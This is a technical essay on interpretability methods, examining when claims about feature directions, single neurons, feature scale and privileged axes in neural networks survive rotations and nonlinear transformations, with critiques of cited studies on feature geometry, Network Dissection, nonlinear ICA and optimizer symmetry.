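Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that near-perpendicularity under this inner product is not a discovery, because almost any set of directions would show it. They tested a follow-up to the work of Park and colleagues that applies the same whitening to hierarchies, such as mammals among animals, in the model Gemma-2B. Using the original code, they replaced the animals with emotions and found that words for joy scattered around zero along the direction for sadness, where they had expected negative values. They got similar results with five categories of unrelated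 words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with the animal categories when the readout matrix was random and untrained.

The first of their two reasons is whitening itself. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the readout vectors perpendicular, and any invented categories would then show the predicted geometry. The three-word vocabulary above is a small example. In two dimensions, whitening turns any three readout vectors into an equilateral triangle unless they lie on a line, so we can't learn anything about the words from the 60-degree angle.

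The second reason applies to real models, which have far more tokens than dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. We should therefore expect cosines near zero between concepts chosen at random.

The objection weakens the evidence from perpendicular concepts, and with it the steering test. The evidence that many concepts have a direction still holds, because the objection doesn't explain why the differences between paired words point in similar directions when the pairs share a concept. Random differences would be nearly perpendicular to each other.

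The result for emotions is also a weaker objection than it looks. Some contexts, such as a sentence about feelings, make both "joy" and "sadness" more likely, and a causal inner product should make properties perpendicular, not opposite, when they can vary freely. Golechha and colleagues worry that a geometry in which opposites look perpendicular is unsuitable for steering in both directions. But in the framework of Park and colleagues, the contrast between sad and joyful would be a single direction, which a researcher can follow either way. The results for random categories and the untrained readout are harder to answer, because a finding about trained models should disappear in those controls.

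In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later used the method to compare 28 contrasts between eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They concede that whitening in high dimensions can make most pairs of contrasts nearly perpendicular, so they interpret only the exceptions. These exceptions match known relationships between the languages, a pattern they consider unlikely to be noise.

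Part of that pattern would appear even with random vectors. The contrasts from English to French and from English to German both subtract English words. If a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of equal length, b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5, and averaging over the same English words gives the same value. Two contrasts that share a language can therefore have a nonzero cosine without any similarity between the other two languages. The four language pairs used by Park and colleagues (English–French, French–German, French–Spanish and German–Spanish) also share languages, so their contrasts can overlap in the same way.

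Contrasts that share no language are more informative. Marinov and colleagues found that the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish texts, whereas the direction for gender did not. Shared word lists cannot directly produce this result, although words spelled alike in several of these languages might. A fair test of the inner product would compute the same overlaps for shuffled word lists of equal size, keeping the same words shared between contrasts, and check whether related languages still overlap more.

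## Judging a claim about a single neuron or axis

The claim that a neuron detects French text is about one coordinate axis. A rotation preserves every angle, but it can mix that axis with others.

### What "this neuron means X" requires

A claim about a neuron involves both a functional, which reads the neuron's value, and a displacement, which is the direction the activation moves when only that neuron changes. Both lie along the neuron's axis. After the running example's map A is applied, this no longer holds for the first feature, because reading it takes both neurons.

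A permutation with scaling keeps the functional and the displacement on the same axis. Suppose the map turns neuron i into neuron j and multiplies its value by c. The displacement becomes c times axis j, and the functional becomes 1/c times axis j. Zeroing a neuron subtracts the displacement multiplied by the functional's value, so c and 1/c cancel. Zeroing neuron j in the new network therefore has the same effect as zeroing neuron i in the old one.

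Permutation combined with scaling is the only kind of invertible linear map that keeps every neuron separate. A claim about what a neuron means can therefore be about the function the network computes only if changing the weights without changing that function can at most permute and scale the neurons. The hidden units of an MLP with ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU meet this condition, but single coordinates of a residual stream with RMSNorm, or of a head's keys or values, do not.

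| Claim about a neuron | Positive scaling only | Negative scaling too |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs activate it most | survives | survives, but highest and lowest may swap |
| Effect of setting it to zero | survives | survives |
| Correlation with a label | survives | survives up to sign |
| Sign of its value | survives | changes |
| Its index in the layer | changes | changes |
| Whether its value exceeds another neuron's | changes | changes |

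At a ReLU or SwiGLU layer, a list of the most active neurons for an input depends on arbitrary scales. If two neurons have values (2,3), the second is larger, but doubling the first gives (4,3) and reverses the order. Dividing each neuron's value by its own standard deviation over a fixed dataset removes this dependence, though the sign may still be arbitrary. A GELU layer allows no such rescaling, so its neurons' raw values can be compared directly.

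Zeroing a neuron can also have a different effect after a rewriting that includes a constant shift. In a sigmoid layer with suitable biases, a unit's value s can become 1 − s. Setting the new unit to zero is then equivalent to setting the old one to one. Replacing the value with its average over a dataset avoids this problem.

### Finding axes from the statistics of the data

Even when the architecture allows rotations, the data may still determine particular axes. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for finding such axes that assumes the data are mixtures of statistically independent quantities. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) illustrates the problem with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, so the recordings are x = Ms, where s contains the voices and M contains the weights. The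 task is to recover s from x without knowing M.

We cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the voices from the recordings. For example, we could double one voice and halve the matching column of M without changing x. So at best we can recover s up to permutation with scaling, which is exactly what a claim about a single axis requires.

ICA usually starts by whitening the recordings. If we give each source a variance of one, the mixing matrix that remains after whitening is orthogonal. In two dimensions, this leaves only one unknown angle. Correlations cannot determine it, because whitened data stay uncorrelated under every rotation.

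ICA finds the angle by using the fact that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution than the variables themselves are. Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian.

If two independent sources are each uniform between −√3 and √3, each has variance one. The average of s⁴ is 9/5, so each has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Rotating them by 45 degrees mixes them, and one coordinate becomes (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Kurtosis adds over independent terms, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴, so the mixture has an excess kurtosis of 2 × (−1.2)/4 = −0.6.

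At a general angle θ from the first source's axis, the kurtosis is −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). It is furthest from zero at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which are the two source axes in both directions. Rotating the data until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible therefore recovers the sources, up to order and sign.

This fails when more than one source is Gaussian. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the data doesn't change its distribution, and no method can find the original axes from it. Hyvärinen and Oja note that a single Gaussian source isn't a problem. With two or more, the non-Gaussian sources can still be found, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other.

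ICA also works when the mixing is not a rotation. Suppose the two features of the running example vary independently and uniformly. Applying A gives the neurons the activations s₁ + s₂ and s₂, and ICA returns the functionals (1,−1) and (0,1), up to scale and order. On the activation (5,3), these functionals give 2 and 3, the original amounts of the two features. Unlike a claim about a neuron, a claim about an ICA component can therefore remain true under every invertible linear map.

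Bird proposes using ICA in networks whose activation functions commute with rotations. In these networks, one can rotate a layer until its neurons are the ICA components, without changing any output.

The axes ICA returns still depend on the dataset and on the assumption that the sources are independent. That assumption can fail. A text's subject and sentiment, for instance, are often correlated. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that ICA returns the least Gaussian directions even when the data do not come from independent sources, so its output is no evidence that the assumption holds. Kurtosis is also sensitive to a few extreme values, so they recommend measures that grow more slowly than the fourth power. If the mixing is nonlinear, independence alone does not identify the sources.

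### Choosing axes with a sparsity penalty

A penalty on the activations during training can also single out axes. A common choice is the L1 penalty, λ(|h₁| + … + |h_d|), which encourages activations with many zeros.

Signed permutations are the only rotations and reflections that leave this penalty unchanged for every vector. Each column of an orthogonal matrix is the image of a coordinate vector such as (1,0), so the squares of its entries add up to one. If the penalty is unchanged, their absolute values also add up to one. Squaring the sum of the absolute values gives the sum of squares plus twice the product of each pair of absolute values. Both sums equal one, so every product must be zero. The column therefore has a single nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

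Rescaling also changes the L1 penalty, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the outgoing weights to compensate. Researchers therefore usually combine the penalty with a limit on the outgoing weights.

A sparsity penalty distinguishes between rotations, but the axes that minimize it may not be the ones we want. The table compares the original axes with axes rotated by 45 degrees, for two independent sources, each with variance one. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

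| Sources | Excess kurtosis, original | Excess kurtosis, 45° | Average L1 size, original | Average L1 size, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.50 |

The original axes have a lower penalty than the mixture only for the Laplace sources, whose values are usually close to zero. For uniform sources, the mixture has the lower penalty, although ICA would recover the original axes.

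The same can happen with grammatical properties that are present in every sentence. Suppose one neuron is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and another is 1 for passive voice and −1 for active. The L1 size is 2 for every sentence. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees reduces it to 1.41, because only one of the two new neurons is nonzero for any given sentence. One is nonzero only for past passive and present active sentences, and the other only for past active and present passive sentences, so the sparser axes no longer separate tense from voice.

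### Rotating the units of an image classifier

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether the neurons of trained image classifiers are easier to interpret than other directions. An earlier study had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a score:

1. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colors and textures to objects and scenes.
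2. For each unit, here a channel of a convolutional layer, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image positions. They marked the regions above this threshold.
3. They compared these regions with the labeled regions for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the combined area.
4. If the best score was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector of that concept. They then counted the distinct concepts detected in the layer.

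Since each unit has its own threshold, reordering the units or multiplying them by positive numbers doesn't change the count, but a rotation can.

Bau et al. (2017) trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognize types of places. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer could undo it.

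In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) extended the test by repeating the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. When they froze the convolutional layers and retrained the later ones from scratch, accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original units and 51.7 percent with rotated ones, so the later layers could use the rotated units almost as well.

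The extended study also suggests why inspection can mislead. For the concept "heads", the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units looked highly consistent, but over the whole dataset the combination matched the concept less well than the best single unit did.

These results show that neurons in this layer match labeled concepts more often than random directions do, but not that the neurons are the best directions available. A random direction is a weak baseline because in 256 dimensions it mixes all the units, with a typical weight of 1/16 each. A method that searches for interpretable directions might find some that match concepts more often than the neurons do.

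The threshold of 0.04 is also lenient. If a unit's regions and a concept's regions have the same total area, an overlap of 7.7 percent of that area is enough. However, the labels have some independent support. Human raters judged 194 of the 256 units interpretable. They accepted the automatic label as a description of most of the unit's top image patches for 71 percent of those units, compared with 91 percent for human-written descriptions.

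### Removing the activation function

If the nonlinear function is what makes neurons special, rotation should do no harm at a layer without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this prediction on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, a standard classifier that applies ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a version of ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, which reached 76.1 percent accuracy. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at this point.

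They rotated the block outputs and used Bau and colleagues' method to measure the share of interpretable units. The share fell with rotation in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed constant in the modified one and rose in ConvNeXt. The first two results match the prediction.

The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain, because it means the units matched concepts less often than random mixtures did. If training treated all directions alike, we would expect no difference on average. Godfrey and colleagues also report that the share tended to rise inside residual blocks, which they call surprising. They mention this only for the modified ResNet-50 in the main text, but describe it for both versions in the appendix.

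The comparison between the two ResNets is the more controlled one, but Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves and downloaded the weights of the ordinary one, so differences in training may also have contributed to the result. Both networks without the activation function had far fewer interpretable units before any rotation, so there were fewer to lose. The experiment supports a link between ReLU and interpretable units, but training the ordinary ResNet-50 the same way as the modified one would test that link better.

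### Whether a neuron's meaning recurs in another network

Even at a ReLU layer, a neuron in one network may have no match in a second network trained for the same task. Godfrey and colleagues tested for matches by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map. They used 32 pairs of small image classifiers with about 91 percent accuracy, trained from different random seeds.

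When the map could be any affine transformation, the joined networks came close to the original accuracy. When it could only reorder the channels and multiply them by positive numbers, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. Much of the difference between the networks is therefore in the order and scale of their channels. The remaining loss in accuracy suggests that some channels in one network correspond only to combinations of channels in the other. An imperfect search could also contribute, since finding the best permutation is hard.

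The concept a neuron detects can also change when its network continues training. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on places. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. When a network trained on places was trained further on objects, 135 units kept their concept. These counts are based only on each unit's best-scoring label, so a unit with two nearly equal scores could count as changed after a small shift.

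### One axis with several meanings

A privileged axis is one that the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. The neurons of a ReLU layer are privileged whether or not they represent anything a person could name. Similarly, many transformers have a few coordinates with unusually large values, but the size of those values isn't enough to determine what the coordinates represent.

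Zhou and colleagues show one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. The first might represent four-legged animals more broadly. The second has no such obvious description, though the objects may share a shape. The scoring method keeps only the best label for each unit, so a unit with several meanings still counts as a detector of one concept.

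A network can classify images correctly even if each neuron responds to more than one kind. Suppose two ReLU neurons have activations (1,0) for a dog, (0,1) for a horse and (1,1) for a jet. The readout can score dogs by h₁ − h₂, horses by h₂ − h₁ and jets by h₁ + h₂ − 1. The correct class always scores highest, yet each neuron responds to jets and one kind of animal. Permuting and rescaling the neurons does not change this. The claim that the first neuron responds to dogs and jets is about the function, but the claim that it means "dog" is false.

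A layer with d neurons can give at most d features their own neuron. Having enough neurons doesn't guarantee that each feature gets one. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with and without batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's values over a batch of images. Both versions reached about 50 percent accuracy, but the one with batch normalization had significantly fewer interpretable units.

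Network Dissection suggests that batch normalization reduces the number of units that match a concept because it whitens the activations, which makes it easy for training to rotate the axes. But standard batch normalization adjusts each unit separately and doesn't remove correlations between units. Godfrey and colleagues show that it adds only the freedom to rescale each unit by its own positive factor. Whatever the cause, the architecture privileged the same axes in both networks, and fewer of them matched a concept in the network with batch normalization.

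### Recovering known concepts and changing them separately

If the neurons mix several concepts, researchers can look for axes that separate them better. Mueller and colleagues tested how well common methods recover concepts whose true values are known. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that controls each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared the learned features with raw neurons and linear probes.

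One of the measures Mueller and colleagues use finds the feature that correlates best with each concept and averages these correlations. It is 1 when every concept has its own feature, up to order and scale. The probes scored higher than the sparse autoencoders until the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences reached about 0.9. This is unsurprising, since only the probes learned from the labels. They recommend supervised methods when the researcher already knows which concepts to look for.

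Most of the autoencoders' features were informative about only one concept, but it generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible. A statement such as "this feature represents past tense" can therefore be correct about what the feature responds to and still leave out most of the concept.

Raw neurons separated the concepts less well. But for most methods, the activations came from the output of a middle layer, which is in the residual stream, so the result is not evidence about the hidden units of an MLP, where the architecture does single out the neurons.

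Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept without affecting the others. They chose the feature most correlated with a concept's value, such as "past tense", and set that feature to five times its largest activation in the training data. A probe on the last layer measured how much each concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended value by the summed changes in the values of all other concepts.

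Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the reported models and autoencoders. The four concepts have eleven values in all, so each feature could affect seven to nine unintended values. A feature that moved each of these as far as the intended value would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The features were more selective than that on average, but a score of 0.25 means that a typical unintended value moved about half as far as the intended one.

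The choice of feature may explain part of this. A feature that detects a concept in the input may not control it in the output, and changing one feature out of ten may be a poor way to change the whole concept. Mueller and colleagues also note that the sentences they used are much less varied than ordinary text.

When they changed two features at once, the effect was nearly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. This additivity doesn't show that the features control separate concepts, because in a linear network the effects of any two displacements add up, even if both change the same concept. Showing that a feature controls only one concept requires changing the feature and measuring the other concepts as well.

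## Judging a claim about a feature's scale or shape

We can know which axis carries a feature without knowing how the activation along it varies with the feature's value. A neuron that responds only to the length of a text might encode the length itself, its logarithm or its cube. All three carry the same information, but doubling the length doubles the activation only if the neuron encodes the length itself.

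Rewriting a single network rarely creates this ambiguity, because the rewritings listed earlier are all linear apart from constant shifts. It arises between models that fit the same data or give the same outputs, like the earlier pair that carry t and t³. The transformations are elementwise, meaning each feature is transformed by its own unknown invertible function. Most of the relevant theory comes from nonlinear independent component analysis.

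### Why independence cannot undo a nonlinear mixture

Linear ICA recovers independent sources from a linear mixture, up to order and scale. Nonlinear ICA replaces the mixing matrix with an unknown smooth, invertible function f, so the observations x are related to the sources s by x = f(s). Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone does not identify the sources in the nonlinear case. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) describe the construction, which gives, for any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, a function g(x₁,x₂) that is independent of x₁.

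The running example shows how to build one. Suppose the two features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the matrix A mixes them into x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Let g be the position of x₂ within the range that x₁ allows, as a fraction of that range. If x₁ is 0.8, x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so g = x₂/0.8. If x₁ is 1.5, x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1, so g = (x₂ − 0.5)/0.5. Whatever the value of x₁, g is uniform between 0 and 1, so x₁ and g are independent. Together they keep all the information in the data, yet x₁ is the sum of the two features.

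In the linear case, non-Gaussian distributions rule out false solutions. They don't in the nonlinear case, because applying a suitable function to a variable can give it any continuous distribution. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) describes a second construction that uses this fact. It applies a separate function to each source to make it Gaussian, rotates the result, and then reverses the first step. For sources uniform between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation takes (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.82). The new variables are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources.

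### How an observed context helps

Observing an auxiliary variable alongside x can solve this problem. This variable, called the context c, could be the time of a recording, a class label or an image's caption. The sources must be independent within each context, and their distributions must change between contexts. A false solution must then produce sources that look independent in every context at once.

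If two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in one context, rotating them by 45 degrees leaves them independent. If their variances are 1 and 4 in another context, the same rotation gives them a correlation of −0.6, which shows that they have been mixed.

Hyvärinen and colleagues turn this idea into a training task. A network receives pairs (x, c), some real and some with the contexts shuffled, and learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. Its score must be a sum of terms that each depend on c and a single hidden unit. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each hidden unit recovers one source up to an invertible function.

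For n sources, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 contexts that affect the sources' distributions in sufficiently different ways, so 50 sources need at least 101 contexts. Hyvärinen and colleagues concede that this is the theorem's only assumption that is neither weak nor natural.

### Recovery in two steps

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a related theorem for variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate data from unobserved numbers called latents. An ordinary VAE draws its latents from one fixed distribution, and no such model is identifiable. For instance, the generator can compensate for a rotation of Gaussian latents with equal variances, leaving the distribution of the data unchanged. Their variant, iVAE, lets the latents' distribution depend on the context.

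The model is x = f(z) + noise, where f never sends two different z to the same point. Given the context, the n latents are independent, and the log-density of each has the form

log p(zᵢ|c) = λᵢ₁(c)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(c)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ) + (a function of zᵢ) + (a function of c).

The functions T are the sufficient statistics, and the context can affect a latent's distribution only through their coefficients λ. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the statistics are z and z².

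The first step of the theorem recovers these statistics up to a linear map. Suppose two models, the second marked with a prime, give the same distribution of x in every context.

1. Under a mild condition on the noise, the distributions must already agree before the noise enters.
2. Equate the logarithms of the two densities, and subtract the equation for one context from the equation for another. Everything that doesn't depend on the context cancels, including the effect of f on the density.
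3. Do this for nk + 1 contexts whose λ vectors differ in linearly independent ways. Solving the nk resulting equations gives T(z) = BT′(z′) + b, with the same invertible matrix B and vector b for every input.

The argument is much like the earlier proof that models with equal probabilities have linearly related final representations, with the vectors λ(c) in place of the readout vectors and T(z) in place of the representation.

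The second step removes the mixing. If k is at least 2, it is enough that the statistics are twice differentiable and that f has all its second-order cross derivatives. Under these conditions, Khemakhem and colleagues show that, for each latent of one model, the product of its slopes with respect to any two latents of the other is zero. Each latent therefore depends on only one latent of the other model, and B just matches them up. If k is 1, f needs continuous partial derivatives and the statistic must not be monotonic (always increasing or always decreasing), which allows z² but rules out z.

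If independent Gaussian latents have fixed and equal variances, changes in their means between contexts are not enough to identify their axes. Rotating the latents gives another set that is also independent and Gaussian in every context, with rotated means. For example, comparing formal and informal texts cannot identify the axes if the texts differ only in the average of each such feature.

The theorem also assumes continuous observations. In the published version, Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that it covered discrete data, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

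### From an unknown function to an unknown scale

In a simulation with five observed variables and 40 contexts, iVAE recovered the latents with a mean correlation above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed. Like the score Mueller and colleagues used, this correlation reaches 1 only when the relation is linear, so iVAE's result was stronger than recovery up to an arbitrary function requires.

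Gaussian latents may explain this. If both models use the statistics z and z², matched latents satisfy z = αz′ + βz′² + γ, and z² is also a quadratic in z′. Squaring the first equation gives a β²z′⁴ term. A quadratic has no fourth-power term, so β must be zero, and only a scale and a shift remain unknown.

The scale here comes from the assumption that the latents are Gaussian. A model that assumed they were cubes of Gaussian variables would fit the data equally well and recover the cube of each latent instead.

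Zheng and colleagues obtain a similar result without a context by restricting the mixing function. They require each source to be the only one shared by some group of observed variables, and the fitted model to use as few connections as possible. Under some technical conditions, this recovers each source up to an invertible function. If the mixing function also preserves volume and the sources are Gaussian, that function is linear.

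Either Gaussian sources or a volume-preserving mixing function is enough to make each elementwise function linear plus a shift, if the assumption holds for both the true and the fitted model. A continuous invertible function of one variable that turns one Gaussian into another has to have this form. If both mixing functions preserve volume, the slopes of the elementwise functions must multiply to 1 in absolute value at every point. Varying one source while holding the others fixed then shows that each slope is constant.

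### What survives when z becomes z³

Suppose a feature z takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a second model holds z³ instead.

| Property | First model, z | Second model, z³ | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the values | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 8 | yes |
| Threshold that picks out the highest value | 1.5 | 3.375 | yes, at a new number |
| Mutual information with z | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | yes |
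| Steps between values | 1 and 1 | 1 and 7 | no |
| Mean | 1 | 3, although 1³ = 1 | no |
| Correlation with z | 1 | 0.92 | no |

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, depends on how often their values occur together, not on the numbers that label those values. Even a decreasing function such as −z³ preserves it, though it reverses the order of the values.

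Cubing a feature's values can even reverse which of two groups has the higher mean. A group of texts with the values 0, 0 and 2 has a lower mean than a group in which every value is 1, but after cubing, the first group's mean is 2.67 and the second's is still 1. The medians keep their order. Cubing can also introduce a correlation. If z is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, a label that is 1 when z is 0 or 2, and 0 when z is 1, has no correlation with z but a correlation of 0.40 with z³.

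Linear probes for sums of features fail as well. For two such features, the pairs (1,1), (2,0) and (0,2) all add up to 2, but cubing turns them into (1,1), (8,0) and (0,8). These points don't lie on a line, so a linear probe that returns 2 for all three must return 2 everywhere. If the features can also take the value 3, no linear probe on the cubes can correctly classify whether the sum is at least 4. Only the first of the pairs (2,2) and (3,0) reaches that threshold, but its cubes add up to 16, while those of the second add up to 27. By symmetry, unequal weights don't help.

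### Linearity, doubling and circles

"The model represents this quantity linearly" applies only to one network, at the point where its activations are read. It also depends on the units, because a linear function of the activations that gives a price doesn't give the price's logarithm. As noted earlier, another model with the same outputs may have no matching linear probe. Without further evidence, we can claim only that some coordinate in that model always rises or always falls as the quantity increases.

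This problem doesn't arise for a binary property. A straight line passes through any two points, so any invertible function of two values amounts to a scaling and a shift. This limits what scores on categories can show about scale. Mueller and colleagues measure explicitness, which is high when simple classifiers can recover a concept. They treat a perfect score, together with perfect scores on three other measures, as evidence that only sign and order remain unknown. In their tests, sparse autoencoders scored high on explicitness, but the concepts were categories such as tense and subject, so the result is little evidence of how these features encode lengths or dates.

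"Twice the activation means twice the feature" is a stronger claim because it requires a meaningful zero as well as a linear scale. If the activation is z³, where z is the feature's value, doubling the activation from 1 to 2 raises z only from 1 to about 1.26. If the activation is z + 10, doubling z from 1 to 2 raises the activation only from 11 to 12. A ReLU neuron has a natural zero, but a whole range of feature values may produce it.

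A claim that a feature lies on a circle depends on the scale of two coordinates. If the twelve months are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbors are 0.52 apart. Cubing both coordinates turns the circle into a four-pointed star, and the distances between successive months become 0.37, 0.74 and 0.37, in a repeating pattern. The months still form a closed loop in the same order, so a claim about cyclic order remains true, but claims about roundness or equal spacing don't. The theorems above don't identify the two coordinates, because the coordinates aren't independent. For example, when one is 1, the other must be 0.

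### What would fix the scale

A linear readout downstream can fix a feature's scale. Suppose the feature's value z adds directly to the log odds of one output over another. Values of 0, 1 and 2 then multiply the odds by 1, 2.7 and 7.4. A model that stored z³ instead and read it linearly would multiply them by 1, 2.7 and 2,981, so the two models would give different outputs. Equal steps along such a feature at the final layer therefore produce equal changes in log odds, but don't necessarily correspond to equal changes in the quantity the feature represents, such as text length. An MLP between the feature and the readout removes the constraint on scale.

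A sum inside the network can also fix the scales of two features relative to each other. Suppose a later result depends on z₁ + z₂ in one model and on g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) in another, and different sums always give different results. If the results agree, then g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) = φ(z₁ + z₂) for some function φ. Differentiating with respect to z₁ shows that the slope of g₁ at z₁ equals the slope of φ at z₁ + z₂. Changing z₂ alone changes z₁ + z₂ but not the slope of g₁ at z₁, so φ has a constant slope, and g₁ and g₂ are linear with that same slope, apart from a shift.

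When neither constraint applies, a researcher can still measure the activation at known values of the quantity and report the whole calibration curve. The curve describes that network and doesn't require other networks to share its scale.

### How much data recovery takes

The identifiability theorems assume unlimited data, and good performance on the training task does not guarantee that a model has recovered the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the context. On these data, an earlier contrastive method classified the contexts accurately but did not separate the sources.

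*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) gave the first finite-sample analysis of the method of Hyvärinen and colleagues. Lyu and Fu measure how well the sources separate, not whether their scale is right, and find that separation improves with more samples. Their measure is the size of the second-order cross derivatives of the map from learned to true sources. This measure does not detect linear mixing. For example, the running example's A sends (y₁, y₂) to (y₁ + y₂, y₂), and the cross derivatives of this map are all zero. Ruling out such mixtures also requires a bound on the products of first derivatives.

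Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims that the required number of samples is proportional to d/(ε²Δ), up to a term for the confidence level. Here d is the number of sources, ε is one minus the mean correlation, and Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the sources' distributions in two contexts. Jiang recommends 500d/Δ samples as a rule of thumb for an error of 0.10. Neither the proof nor the experiments support these figures.

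Using this error measure assumes that the ambiguity discussed in this section is absent. If z is a standard Gaussian and the network learns z³, the correlation between them is 0.77, so the error stays near 0.23 however much data is used. Requiring Δ to be positive is also too weak to rule out rotations. Two Gaussian sources with variance 1 and means (0,0) in one context and (1,0) in another have a Δ of 0.5, but rotating them leaves them independent in both contexts.

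The upper bound depends on an excess loss that shrinks in proportion to d/n for n samples. But the inequality in the proof contains a term proportional to √(d/n), which shrinks more slowly, and the final step drops the square root. If the square root is kept, the required number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴. The matching lower bound also fails, because it counts the samples needed to learn the signs of the sources' means, which don't affect the error measure.

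Jiang increased the number of samples from 500 to 10,000, which should have cut the error by a factor of 4.5. In the best of the nine configurations in the main comparison, the fitted trend in the error fell by less than half a percent. When the network started near the true solution, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.51, but at the predicted rate it would have fallen to 0.13. These runs had ten sources and only five contexts, while the theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 21 contexts for that many sources.

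The practical rule also conflicts with the paper's own results. The paper reports that 5,000 samples are enough for an error of 0.10 with ten sources and Δ = 1 in one experiment, but it reports errors between 0.53 and 0.65 in another experiment with the same sample size, number of sources and Δ.

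## Checking whether the optimizer has singled out axes

A coordinate axis can be special even when the architecture treats all directions alike, as in a residual stream with RMSNorm. In many trained language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values many times larger than the rest, regardless of the input. Something during training must have favored those axes, most likely the optimizer, which converts gradients into weight changes.

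### Why gradient descent favors no axis

Gradient descent cannot favor an axis if the architecture allows rotations and the random starting weights are equally likely in every orientation. To prove this, let θ be the list of the network's weights and L(θ) the training loss. Rotating the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix Q means multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by Q and undoing Q in every matrix that reads from it, which gives a new list of weights, Rθ. R is also an orthogonal map, because multiplying a weight matrix by Q preserves the sum of its squared entries. The network's outputs stay the same, so L(Rθ) = L(θ) for every θ.

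1. Differentiating this equation gives Rᵀ∇L(Rθ) = ∇L(θ). Since R is orthogonal, ∇L(Rθ) = R∇L(θ), so the gradient rotates along with the weights.
2. A step with learning rate η replaces θ with F(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). By step 1, F(Rθ) = Rθ − ηR∇L(θ) = RF(θ). The update therefore commutes with rotations.
3. Suppose the starting weights θ₀ have a rotation-symmetric distribution, meaning that Rθ₀ has the same distribution as θ₀. After one update the weights are θ₁ = F(θ₀), and rotating them gives Rθ₁ = F(Rθ₀). This has the same distribution as F(θ₀), which is θ₁.
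4. The same argument applies to every later update, so the trained weights keep the symmetric distribution.

In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a random batch of data. The proof still works because it holds for any fixed order of batches. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that SGD commutes with rotations and notes that this remains true with momentum, which averages past gradients.

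The symmetry is a property of the distribution over training runs. Each run ends with its features in definite directions, but those directions are no more likely to lie along the axes than along any other direction. In two dimensions, a feature would be as likely to end up near (0.71, 0.71) as near (1, 0).

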